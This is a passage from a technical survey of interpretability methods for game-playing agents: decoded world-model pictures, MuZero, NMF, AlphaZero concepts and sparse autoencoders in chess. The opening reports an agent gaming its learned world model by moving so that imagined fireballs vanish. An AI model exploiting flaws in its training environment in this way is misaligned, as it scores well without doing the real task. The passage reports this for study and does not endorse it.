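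The agent exploited its world model more clearly in their early experiments. In some games, it moved in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all, and when a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. The controller had access to the world model's whole hidden state, so evolution could find movements that pushed that state into regions where the model's predictions were wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as optimising against the quirks of a neural network. Pixel searches have a similar problem when they return noise that strongly activates a unit.

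A higher temperature makes such tricks less reliable because the simulation no longer responds to the same movements the same way every time. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the harder imagined one. At 1.30, the imagined game seems to have become too hard to learn from.

A decoded game may show no fireballs even if the network has learned about them, because the temperature is too low or the controller is exploiting a flaw in the simulation. Pictures of imagined play should therefore come with the temperature and the source of the actions. Errors in the pictures can also be harmless. The imagined room often had the wrong number of monsters, but the controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 still solved the game.

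### Dreamer and its successors

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their world model once, on random play, whereas Dreamer agents keep collecting new experience and retraining their model on it. Xu and colleagues explain that Dreamer's model learns two ways to estimate its current hidden state, one that uses the latest observation and one that predicts the state without it. Only the second is available during imagination.

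Dreamer uses its decoder in training, although its policy never uses the decoded pictures. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the model must reconstruct each frame from its hidden state, so all the information about the frame has to pass through that state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

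In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 using only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. The policy first learned to imitate the recordings and then improved inside the world model, without playing the real game. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it found a diamond in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. Hafner and colleagues decoded some of the imagined training sequences, which showed the agent breaking blocks and using tools and crafting tables.

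They also let a person play inside Dreamer 4's world model with a mouse and keyboard. This is a more demanding check than watching the agent's own imagined games, because the player can try anything. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model they tested. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis soon drew large structures that nobody had built, presumably because in recorded play a few blocks are often the start of a building. In Dreamer 4, inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and the model could take only the last 9.6 seconds into account.

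Some newer Dreamer variants have no decoder. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two of them. NE-Dreamer learns to predict the encoder's output for the next frame, and R2-Dreamer learns to match its hidden state to the encoder's output for the current frame. To see what these agents imagine, a researcher would have to train a decoder afterwards.

### Pictures that hold up only for the agent's own play

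A world model learns mostly from situations that its agent gets into, so it may be wrong about other situations. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that errors compound along the trajectories the policy chooses.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested the world models of five agents. They froze each model and let a separate policy, trained in real Pong, play inside it. When the agents' original policies chose the actions, the decoded games looked consistent. With the separate policy, the ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model, the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's, and the paddle in STORM's didn't respond properly to the actions.

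They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in real Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21.

| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

These results come from one training run per agent, but the gap also appeared in games other than Pong. Lu and colleagues repeated the test for four of the models on 26 Atari games, and for each model the new policies did worse than the original agents in at least 22 games.

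Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to play well with a poor model because the model only has to be accurate near the agent's current behaviour, and fresh data from the real game keeps correcting it. To test this, they froze the models partway through training while the policies went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, but Simulus didn't, so this explanation can be only part of the answer.

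The ball may vanish for a simpler reason, which is that leaving out such a small object barely increases the model's training loss, as with a plain VAE. When Lu and colleagues added an extra penalty for errors in the ball's pixels, policies trained on the generated pictures improved by 5.8 to 12.0 points for four of the five models, though they still played badly.

A model may still represent the ball even if the ball disappears from the game it imagines. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on two world models, DIAMOND and IRIS, in Pong and Breakout. Linear probes could read the positions of objects from both models, and more flexible probes did only slightly better. Zhang used different trained copies of DIAMOND from those Lu's group used, but the two sets of results are compatible, since a model can encode where the ball is now and still lose track of it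 over many steps.

### MuZero, which is not trained to draw

MuZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's tree search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, whereas MuZero's search uses a learned dynamics network. A prediction network then gives a policy and a value for each hidden state. Training takes a recorded game, steps the hidden state forward along the recorded moves, and minimises

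L = Σₖ [ lᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) ]

Here pₖ, vₖ and rₖ are the policy, value and reward that the network predicts after k imagined steps. The targets are πₖ, the move preferences that the tree search arrived at, zₖ, the result of the game or a later estimate of it, and uₖ, the actual reward. (The formula leaves out a standard penalty on large weights.)

No term in MuZero's training loss compares a hidden state with the board or screen, so a hidden state can omit whatever doesn't help to predict the policy, value and reward. If two Go positions differed only in a way that never changed the best moves or the result, MuZero could give both the same hidden state, and no decoder could tell them apart. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, says the agent can invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.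 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls such a model "value-equivalent".

To get pictures from MuZero, a researcher has to add a decoder. One way is to freeze the trained agent, record pairs of hidden states and true frames, and train a decoder to predict the frame from the state. The agent stays as it was. The other way is to train the decoder together with the agent by adding a term to the loss:

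L + λ_d Σₖ lᵈ(oₖ, d(sₖ))

where oₖ is the true frame k steps later, lᵈ measures how far the picture is from it, and λ_d sets the weight of this term. The gradient of the new term also reaches the encoder and the dynamics network, so it pushes them to keep information that ordinary MuZero might discard.

### Hidden states that drift apart

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, studied two tasks small enough to plot: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and driving a car up a hill (MountainCar). Their hidden states had only four or eight numbers. They drew these in three dimensions with principal component analysis, without decoding them into screens.

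The car's situation consists of a position and a velocity, so a grid of situations could be run through MuZero's encoder. The hidden states formed a bent and stretched version of the grid, with situations of similar value close together. MuZero had largely recovered the position and velocity even though it was not trained to do so.

They then followed the same series of actions in two ways, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and imagining the rest. The two paths should have matched, but across experiments they repeatedly ended up in different regions of the latent space.

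Because imagined states differ from encoded frames, a decoder trained only on encoded frames may produce nonsense images from imagined states, even when those states contain the right information. Its training data should therefore also include imagined states, each paired with the frame that actually followed.

de Vries and colleagues tried two penalties to keep the paths together. The first penalised the distance between imagined and encoded states, and the second was a decoder term like the one above. Neither helped in CartPole. In MountainCar both made learning faster, especially the distance penalty, but all versions eventually played equally well.

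The MountainCar agents were also tested "blindfolded", meaning they saw the real situation only at intervals. All of them still solved the task with one observation every 10 steps, and one version trained with the distance penalty solved it with one every 200. This result comes from a single run, but it tests the imagined states through play and doesn't depend on the quality of a decoder.

### Decoded boards and screens

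In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) decoded full boards and screens by training a decoder alongside MuZero on five games. The first two columns of results compare this agent's play with that of a MuZero trained without a decoder, using Elo ratings for the board games and game scores for the others.

| Game | Play without decoder | Play with decoder | Picture of the current frame | Picture after imagined steps |
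|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1,000 | 1,089 | Stones correct | Good for a few steps, blurred by 20 |
| Gomoku | 1,000 | 1,049 | Mostly correct, some blurred false stones | Good for a few steps, blurred by 20 |
| Breakout | 383 | 359 | Ball missing | Paddle, blocks and score can blur |
| Ms. Pacman | 3,733 | 4,529 | Moving objects unclear | Pacman, ghosts and score can blur |
| Pong | 20.1 | 19.7 | Ball blurred | Ball and score can blur |

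Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder doesn't significantly affect play overall. The differences for individual games mean little. The 89-point difference in Go would correspond to winning about 62% of games, but when the researchers varied the training weights, Go ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

They decoded the hidden states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined steps and plotted the average errors over 500 recent games. The errors generally grew with the number of steps in all five games, but less in the board games. When the model imagined a whole game from its first frame, the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones overall. The decoded Atari screens stayed close when the model imagined only five steps at a time, but not over a whole game. This may be because training never took the model more than five steps ahead.

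Researchers can also use the decoder to inspect the tree search. In Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, the search sometimes placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after the game had ended. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurred. In a separate measurement, the value estimate stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end of the game. The hidden states apparently still encoded who had won, so a state that decodes to a blurred board may still be useful for planning.

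MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model partly because its tree search averages the values of many imagined positions. In Go, the model's values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging removed much of the error. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of imagined positions per move. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) adds that the model is less accurate for policies unlike the one that collected its data, and that the network's move preferences take some account of this uncertainty during the search.

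### What a decoded picture proves

If a decoder correctly draws something that varies from frame to frame, such as a ball's position, on frames it never trained on, the hidden state must contain information about it. A successful probe gives the same kind of evidence, but a decoder gives it for every pixel at once. This evidence doesn't show that the agent uses the information. If the decoder was trained alongside the agent, the information may be in the hidden state only because the decoder needed it to reconstruct the frame.

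When a decoder correctly reproduces a detail that rarely varies, this doesn't show that the agent's hidden state encodes that detail. Seaquest's seabed always looks much the same, so a decoder can memorise it and draw it perfectly even if the hidden state contains no information about it. In a chess opening, a decoder could put a white rook on a1 every time and almost always be right.

When the hidden state lacks a detail that varies, the decoded picture depends on how the decoder was trained. A decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by drawing the average of all frames that fit the hidden state. If a white ball on a black screen is equally likely to be in either of two separate places, the decoder draws two half-bright balls. With 100 equally likely places, each ball has 1% brightness and is too faint to see. A decoder that samples realistic pictures, as diffusion models do,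 draws one sharp ball in a plausible place instead. That picture looks better but is more misleading. Decoding the same hidden state several times would show that the ball's position is a guess, because it would change between pictures.

A weak decoder can also cause missing or blurred objects. Guei and colleagues varied the weight λ_d in Breakout and found that the decoded screens were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The agents' scores showed no such trend, and the highest score, 384, came from an agent trained with a weight of 1. Either the low-weight agents' hidden states lacked the information, or their decoders had learned too little at such a low weight to read it. Freezing those agents and training a stronger decoder on their hidden states would help to tell which.

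Sometimes the pictures come from a separate model rather than the agent's hidden states. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, a VAE learned to compress and redraw the CoinRun frames that each agent had collected. The redrawn frames were blurry for a DQN and sharp for an agent rewarded for curiosity, and the study takes this as a sign that the DQN's internal representations are weaker. But the VAE never received the agents' activations, so its pictures can reflect which frames an agent collected and how well the VAE learned them, but not how the agent represents them.

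### Controls

The test frames should come from whole games that the decoder never trained on. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the test frames into the training data. Guei and colleagues took their recent games from the last rounds of training, and the network had probably trained on some of them. The games from early in training are less familiar to the final network, and its pictures of them were clearly worse.

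A second control is to fit the same decoder to an untrained network with the same structure. As with probes, a good result for the current frame may not depend on the agent's training. After five imagined steps, the hidden state may still contain the starting frame and the five actions, and a powerful decoder could learn to work out the future from these by itself. If it predicts just as well from an untrained dynamics network, the decoder is doing the predicting. Guei and colleagues don't report this control.

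Researchers should also compare the decoded future with what really happened, and with a simple guess that nothing changes. After one imagined move in 9×9 Go without a capture, 80 of the 81 points are unchanged, so a decoder that ignored the move would still get 98.8% of the board right. A much better test is whether the new stone appears in the right place. For Atari games, the simple guess is that the next frame is the same as the last one.

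To test Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues gave the model 320 frames of held-out Minecraft video, had it generate 16 more steps using the recorded actions, and compared these with the real continuation. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0% matches a model trained without any of the players' actions and 100% matches a model trained with all of them. A model trained with the actions for only 10 hours of video scored 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on another.

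In a game with chance events, a prediction can be reasonable even if it differs from what happened. An imagined monster that fires a second later than the real one isn't necessarily a mistake. A better test would compare how often events occur, such as monsters firing, across many imagined and real games. At a temperature of 0.1, Ha and Schmidhuber's imagined monsters would have failed this test, however realistic each frame looked.

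## Using the real positions that excite a network most

To see what a unit responds to, a researcher can record its activation on every frame while the agent plays as usual, then look at the frames with the highest activations. These real frames are called dataset examples. The method needs no search or decoder. It also needs no gradient, so it works as easily on the 0s and 1s of a chess position as on the pixels of a screen.

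Mathematically, this is activation maximisation with a very strict regulariser. If D is the set of recorded frames, the researcher looks for

x∗ = argmax a(x), with x in D

The earlier formula gives the same result if R(x) is zero for recorded frames and infinite for everything else.

### From a recorded game to a patch

To check their Seaquest pictures, Such and colleagues used a patch finder that searches 2,500 saved time steps of play from each trained network for the inputs that most activate a filter. For a filter in the third layer, each input produces a 7 × 7 map of activations, with one value for each place where the network applies the filter. The program sorts the maps by their highest value, notes where in the map that value lies, and works out which pixels could have influenced it.

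In the standard Atari network, the filters in the three layers are 8, 4 and 3 positions wide and move in steps of 4, 2 and 1. A third-layer activation therefore depends on a patch 8 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels wide. If the peak is in row 2 and column 3 of the map, counting from 0, the patch covers pixel rows 16 to 51 and columns 24 to 59. That is 18% of the screen, enough to hold several objects, so the researcher has to compare many patches to find what they share. The patches for the unit in the Ape-X agent had the player's submarine in common.

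Such and colleagues found no submarine unit in the agents trained with two evolutionary algorithms. Activations in those agents seemed more spread out, so they might represent the submarine with a combination of channels. Someone who ranks frames by one channel at a time could miss this.

The twenty highest activations may all come from nearly identical frames in the same second of play. Recording only occasional frames, or keeping one per game, avoids this.

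### Splitting activations into parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is one way to find useful combinations of channels. It treats the activations at each position on the screen as a sum of a few recurring parts. Here is a made-up example with three channels and two parts:

| What is at the position | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Amount of part 1 | Amount of part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
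| Coin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin, stronger response | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin next to a buzzsaw | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Part 1 is (2, 1, 0) and part 2 is (0, 1, 3). The last row is their sum, (2, 2, 3). Channel B is active in every row, so its top examples would mix coins with buzzsaws. Ranking the rows by the amount of part 1 instead puts the coins first.

The program receives only the activations, as a matrix A with one row per position and one column per channel. It looks for a matrix W of amounts and a matrix H of parts that minimise

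‖A − WH‖², with no negative entries in W or H

The researcher chooses the number of parts. Since nothing can be negative, one part can't cancel out another, which makes the program more likely to find parts that correspond to separate objects.

The CoinRun researchers, whose pixel searches had produced only blurry colour, applied NMF to layer 2b, the third of their network's five convolutional layers. They sampled a few thousand frames at long intervals, split the layer's 32 channels into 16 parts, and displayed the patches where each part was strongest. They could now name what the patches showed, including coins, buzzsaws, walls, the ends of platforms and the corners of boxes. Four of their 16 labels contain the word "or", as in "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", so some parts either respond to more than one thing or were hard to identify from the patches.

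Most of the improvement over the pixel searches probably came from using real frames, and less from NMF. The NMF parts were close to single channels, so ranking frames by channel would have found many of the same objects. Pixel searches aimed at such combinations of channels had also failed.

To find the parts that matter most for the agent's predictions, they then applied NMF to each activation's contribution to the value output. They calculated these contributions with integrated gradients, which scales the layer's activations a up from zero and averages the gradient along the way:

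contribution = a × average of ∇F(αa) for α from 0 to 1

Here F is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into a value, and each activation is multiplied by its own average gradient. Suppose F is ReLU(a − 1) and the only activation, a, is 3. As a goes from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the range and 1 after that, so its average is 2/3 and the contribution is 2. This is exactly how much the activation raises the value, whereas multiplying 3 by the final gradient would give 3.

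This version found only four parts: one each for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left, and one shared by enemies moving right and the agent. The contributions indicate which parts the value output depends on, and the researchers later tested two of them by editing the network's weights.

### A coin direction that also reads speed

CoinRun screens have a fixed layout, with the agent in the middle and two small squares in the top left corner that show its speed. The left square is black when the agent moves left at full speed and white when it moves right at full speed. The same channel could therefore represent speed in the corner and something else in the rest of the screen.

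To check this, the researchers found the frame with the strongest response at each screen position and copied the patch at that position into a composite screen. They limited how often they could use the same frame. The composite shows what a direction responds to in each place.

For the coin direction, the left half of the composite was almost blank, because coins never appear on that side of the screen. The top left corner showed a white square, which means the direction also responds strongly when the agent is running right at full speed. An ordinary list of top examples could easily leave this out if coins took all the highest places. The network's later layers can still separate the two meanings, because they are fully connected and can treat a response in the corner differently from one elsewhere.

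### The diversity hypothesis

The CoinRun researchers found recognisable objects mainly in layer 2b, and only when the network had trained on many randomly generated levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as colour patterns or objects, tend to be interpretable if and only if the training data varied enough at that level. CoinRun randomises where objects go but has few visual patterns. This would explain why the researchers could interpret the object features in layer 2b, while the features in earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colours.

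To test the hypothesis, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then independently judged eight features per network. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and if its effect on the value output made sense. For each number of levels, the table gives the average percentage of unseen levels that the two networks completed, and the lowest, highest and average of the four ratings.

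| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

The overall increase is large, but individual ratings are unreliable. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other only 9%. Nearly all of the increase came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. From 100 to 1,000 levels, the networks got better at unseen levels while their features became no easier to interpret.

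The researchers were not told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from graphs of its value estimate. A network trained on few levels can memorise how long each one takes, which makes the estimate rise smoothly. The researchers also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. They call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

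The low ratings may also partly reflect the scoring rule. The raters assumed that background objects should not affect the value, but a network that has memorised 100 levels could use the background to identify which level it is in. A feature that reliably detected one piece of scenery for this purpose would score badly, even though a person could easily describe it.

The network was also unusual because the researchers had changed a standard design to make it easier to interpret. They thought that using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 helped most, because it concentrated the object features in one layer. In an ordinary network, the same features might be spread over several.

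### Concepts from AlphaZero's choices

NMF splits a network's activations into parts, which people then have to name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find ideas in AlphaZero that chess players had not yet named, and to teach those ideas to grandmasters using real positions.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search chose with weaker lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in one layer's activations that was higher along the chosen line:

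minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Here z⁺ is the layer's activations at some step of the chosen line, and z⁻ is the activations at the same step of a weaker line. The condition must hold for every step and every weaker line. (For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.) Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most entries of v at zero. As printed, the formula allows v to be zero everywhere, so a working version needs a margin, such as v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ + 1. For example, if z⁺ = (3, 1) and z⁻ = (1, 2), the smallest v that meets this condition is (0.5, 0), which uses only the first activation.

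Schut and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on concepts that already had labels. In AlphaZero's last layer before the network splits into policy and value, the method's directions put new pairs of positions in the right order 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, and 76% of the time for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. A random direction would be right about half the time.

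Many of the directions applied to only one position or represented something that players already knew, so the researchers used two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's positions, and trained it on some of those positions to imitate the final version. If the concept was teachable, the earlier version would then agree with the final version more often on the remaining positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

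The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. For each set, they calculated the main directions in which the activations varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed the concept's vector v more accurately than those from human games, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

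The novelty filter measures what appears in human games rather than what people know. Players may understand an idea but rarely use it because it is risky or takes too long to calculate.

To illustrate each surviving concept, the researchers picked prototypes, which are real positions where the chosen line scored higher on v than the weaker line at every step, so an extreme activation alone doesn't qualify a position.

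### The grandmaster study

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved these without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

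| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the teaching puzzles, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where one grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakened the opponent's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on puzzles for that concept.

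All four grandmasters improved, but the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. If the second set happened to be easier, scores would have risen without any learning. The grandmasters may also have learned what AlphaZero's moves tend to look like in general. The researchers had tested for this with the student network by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned the concepts much less well from those. A future study could teach half the players from random AlphaZero positions and give both halves the same final puzzles.

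The grandmasters were scored on whether they chose AlphaZero's move, which could also have hidden some learning. In the final puzzles, they often mentioned that move in their comments and then chose another. On one concept, which involved giving up material for space, a grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the training but missed the right move in another puzzle afterwards.

### Sparse features in chess networks

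A sparse autoencoder is another way to find directions without deciding in advance what they should mean. It is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations h from a list of features f, few of which are active at once:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the second term keeps most features at zero. As in NMF, the amounts in f can't be negative, but the directions in W_d can have negative entries. There are usually more features than units in the layer. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations.

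Interpretations of features can depend heavily on a few chosen examples, as in an early study of Leela Chess Zero. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, used pairs of better and worse lines, as Schut and colleagues had, and trained some features to represent their differences. He interpreted one feature as the safety of pieces and another as a threat by a rook, using examples from the 16 samples that activated each feature most. He describes these features as cherry-picked. A probe trained to recognise the better lines from the features meant to distinguish them was right in 57.5% of the cases it labelled as better. A probe using the features meant to be common to both lines was right in 54.1%, so the training had hardly separated the two groups of features.

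*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tests its interpretations more strictly. The researchers looked at the squares where a feature was most active and proposed a meaning. They then wrote a rule for that meaning and checked it on many more activations, counting a feature as active on a square if its activation there was above 10% of its maximum. Precision is the percentage of active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the percentage of fitting squares that are active.

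| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

A third of the squares where the last feature was active had no mate threat that fitted the rule. The researchers point out that their test counts weak activations on irrelevant squares as errors, and they think low recall often means that a feature covers only one type of the situation described in the rule. Even so, someone looking only at the strongest activations could not tell that the mate feature is much less reliable than the knight feature.

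The same researchers asked three chess players to rate how consistent the top activations were, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and ordinary units 2.05, so the extra training seems to produce features that are easier to name.

*Chessformer* (2026) describes transcoder features from Maia-3, a network that processes each square separately, so researchers can trace an activation to a particular square. Many of the 8,192 features seemed to correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, with the strongest activations on the squares involved. The paper shows the positions that most strongly activate the first 20 features in each layer, rather than features chosen for being easy to interpret.

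In *Playing Dumb*, the newest study, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on Maia-2, which predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They used a program to label positions for 172 concepts and selected the features most closely associated with each label, rather than choosing features by their top examples. They studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one.

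Probes read the concepts from Maia-2's activations with about 96% accuracy on average at every rating setting. At settings below 1200, the network chose the best move in only 14.4% of these positions. That share rose to 42.7% when Jiao and colleagues strengthened the features for the relevant concept, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features. The network apparently encoded the concepts at the low settings but made little use of them. The top examples for a threatened queen could therefore look equally convincing at low and high settings, even if the network saved the queen only at the high one.

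### How the strongest examples mislead

A list of top examples covers only the top of a unit's range. For example, a unit might count the white pieces attacking f7, a square next to Black's king. Its sixteen strongest positions might each have four or more attackers and look like the final moves of a winning attack, so a viewer would call it a checkmate unit. In most games, though, a single bishop on c4 in the opening would activate it. Likewise, the top examples for the Heist channels that responded to all four objects could show only one of them. Drawing examples from several levels of activation, including zero, would correct this.

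Real frames also contain things that usually appear alongside whatever a unit responds to. In CoinRun, both coins and long walls appear at the end of every level. A unit that responds only to the wall could have a coin in nearly all its top frames, and cropping to a patch wouldn't help if the two were close together. The CoinRun researchers suspect that the network itself mixes such features together. Suppose its value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both total 2%, so training does little to favor one over the other. This might explain why the buzzsaw direction sometimes raised the value estimate at one position and lowered it at the next.

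A few examples can also share properties by chance. If a property occurs in half of all chess positions, four random positions will all have it one time in sixteen. Someone who checks 100 such properties should expect to find about six that all four positions have. The grandmasters saw only four puzzles per concept, but they also saw AlphaZero's calculations, which most people looking at top examples don't have.

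Editing a real example is a direct way to test which of several features that appear together causes a unit to activate. In a chess position, a researcher can remove one piece at a time and record the activation after each change, checking that the position is still legal. In CoinRun, one could remove the coin and leave the wall. If the activation stays the same, the unit wasn't responding to the coin in that frame, even if many of its top examples contain one.

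## Checking whether a generated picture reflects normal processing

A generated frame may excite a unit through different steps from those the network uses on real frames during play. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture that looks like fine noise to a person but that a photograph classifier labels "bell pepper". The picture excites the "bell pepper" output but gives a viewer no idea how the classifier recognises real peppers.

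A generated picture could show a pattern that never affects a unit during play. Suppose a unit adds two signals. One is 1.5 when a coin is on the screen and 0 otherwise. The other responds to alternating black and white pixels, which the game never draws. During play the second signal is always 0, so the unit detects coins perfectly. But if a search for the picture that most activates the unit can raise the second signal to 10, it will fill the screen with alternating pixels, and the picture may contain no coin.

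The picture generated for the six-pixel coin detector, described under pixel shortcuts, is unrecognisable but accurate, because the same six pixels activate the unit in play. A recognisable picture can still misrepresent what activates a unit in play, so a picture's appearance doesn't show whether it reflects normal processing. Researchers have developed more direct tests, but mostly for image classifiers, and the results may not hold for networks that play games.

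### Predicting what excites a unit

If a picture shows what a unit normally responds to, it should help people predict the unit's response to real images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. Participants looked at examples that strongly activated a channel, usually next to examples that activated it least, and chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. In some trials the examples were pictures generated by the search method in *Feature Visualization*, and in others they were real photographs.

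| Examples shown | Correct with synthesised pictures | Correct with real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (second experiment, 23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest (second experiment) | about 65% | 73% |

Without any examples, participants in the first experiment did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Synthesised pictures helped them, but real photographs helped more. People with experience of neural networks did no better than people without it. Results were also similar for channels that the researchers had picked because they seemed easy to interpret.

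The researchers designed the task so that participants would perform as well as possible. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range, so participants never had to tell a strong response from a moderate one.

In a game, real examples might outperform synthesised pictures by even more, because two frames from the same CoinRun level can be nearly identical. A participant could then match a new frame to an example without knowing what the unit detects, so the examples and the test frames should come from different levels. Synthesised pictures would help only if they were about as recognisable as those from a photograph classifier, and the CoinRun pictures were not. The finding about experience may not apply to chess, because recognising a pin requires knowledge of the game, whereas anyone can recognise a dog's ear in a photograph.

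### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

*Feature Visualization* claims that synthesised pictures isolate causes. If so, people who have seen them should be good at predicting what happens when part of an image disappears. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers.

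They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square in a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more.

People were right 60% of the time without any examples and 67–68% of the time with nine synthesised pictures. They scored 66–67% with real photographs, with a mixture of real and synthesised pictures, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch. Simple rules that ignore the channel, such as always choosing the copy in which the main object is easier to see, reached 63%. The two researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only slightly better than the online participants.

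The synthesised pictures therefore gave people little or no special insight into causes. However, a large square often covers several things, so a participant who knew what mattered might still have been unable to choose. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the squares limited the test's precision.

Game software can run a more precise version of this test, because it can remove a coin and fill in the background, or take one bishop off a chessboard, without changing anything else. Synthesised pictures might also have a bigger advantage over real examples in games than in photographs. Photographs show birds both on branches and in the sky, so real examples partly reveal whether the bird or the branch matters to the network. In CoinRun, the coin and the end-of-level wall always appear together, so real frames reveal much less about which one matters.

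### Networks built to mislead

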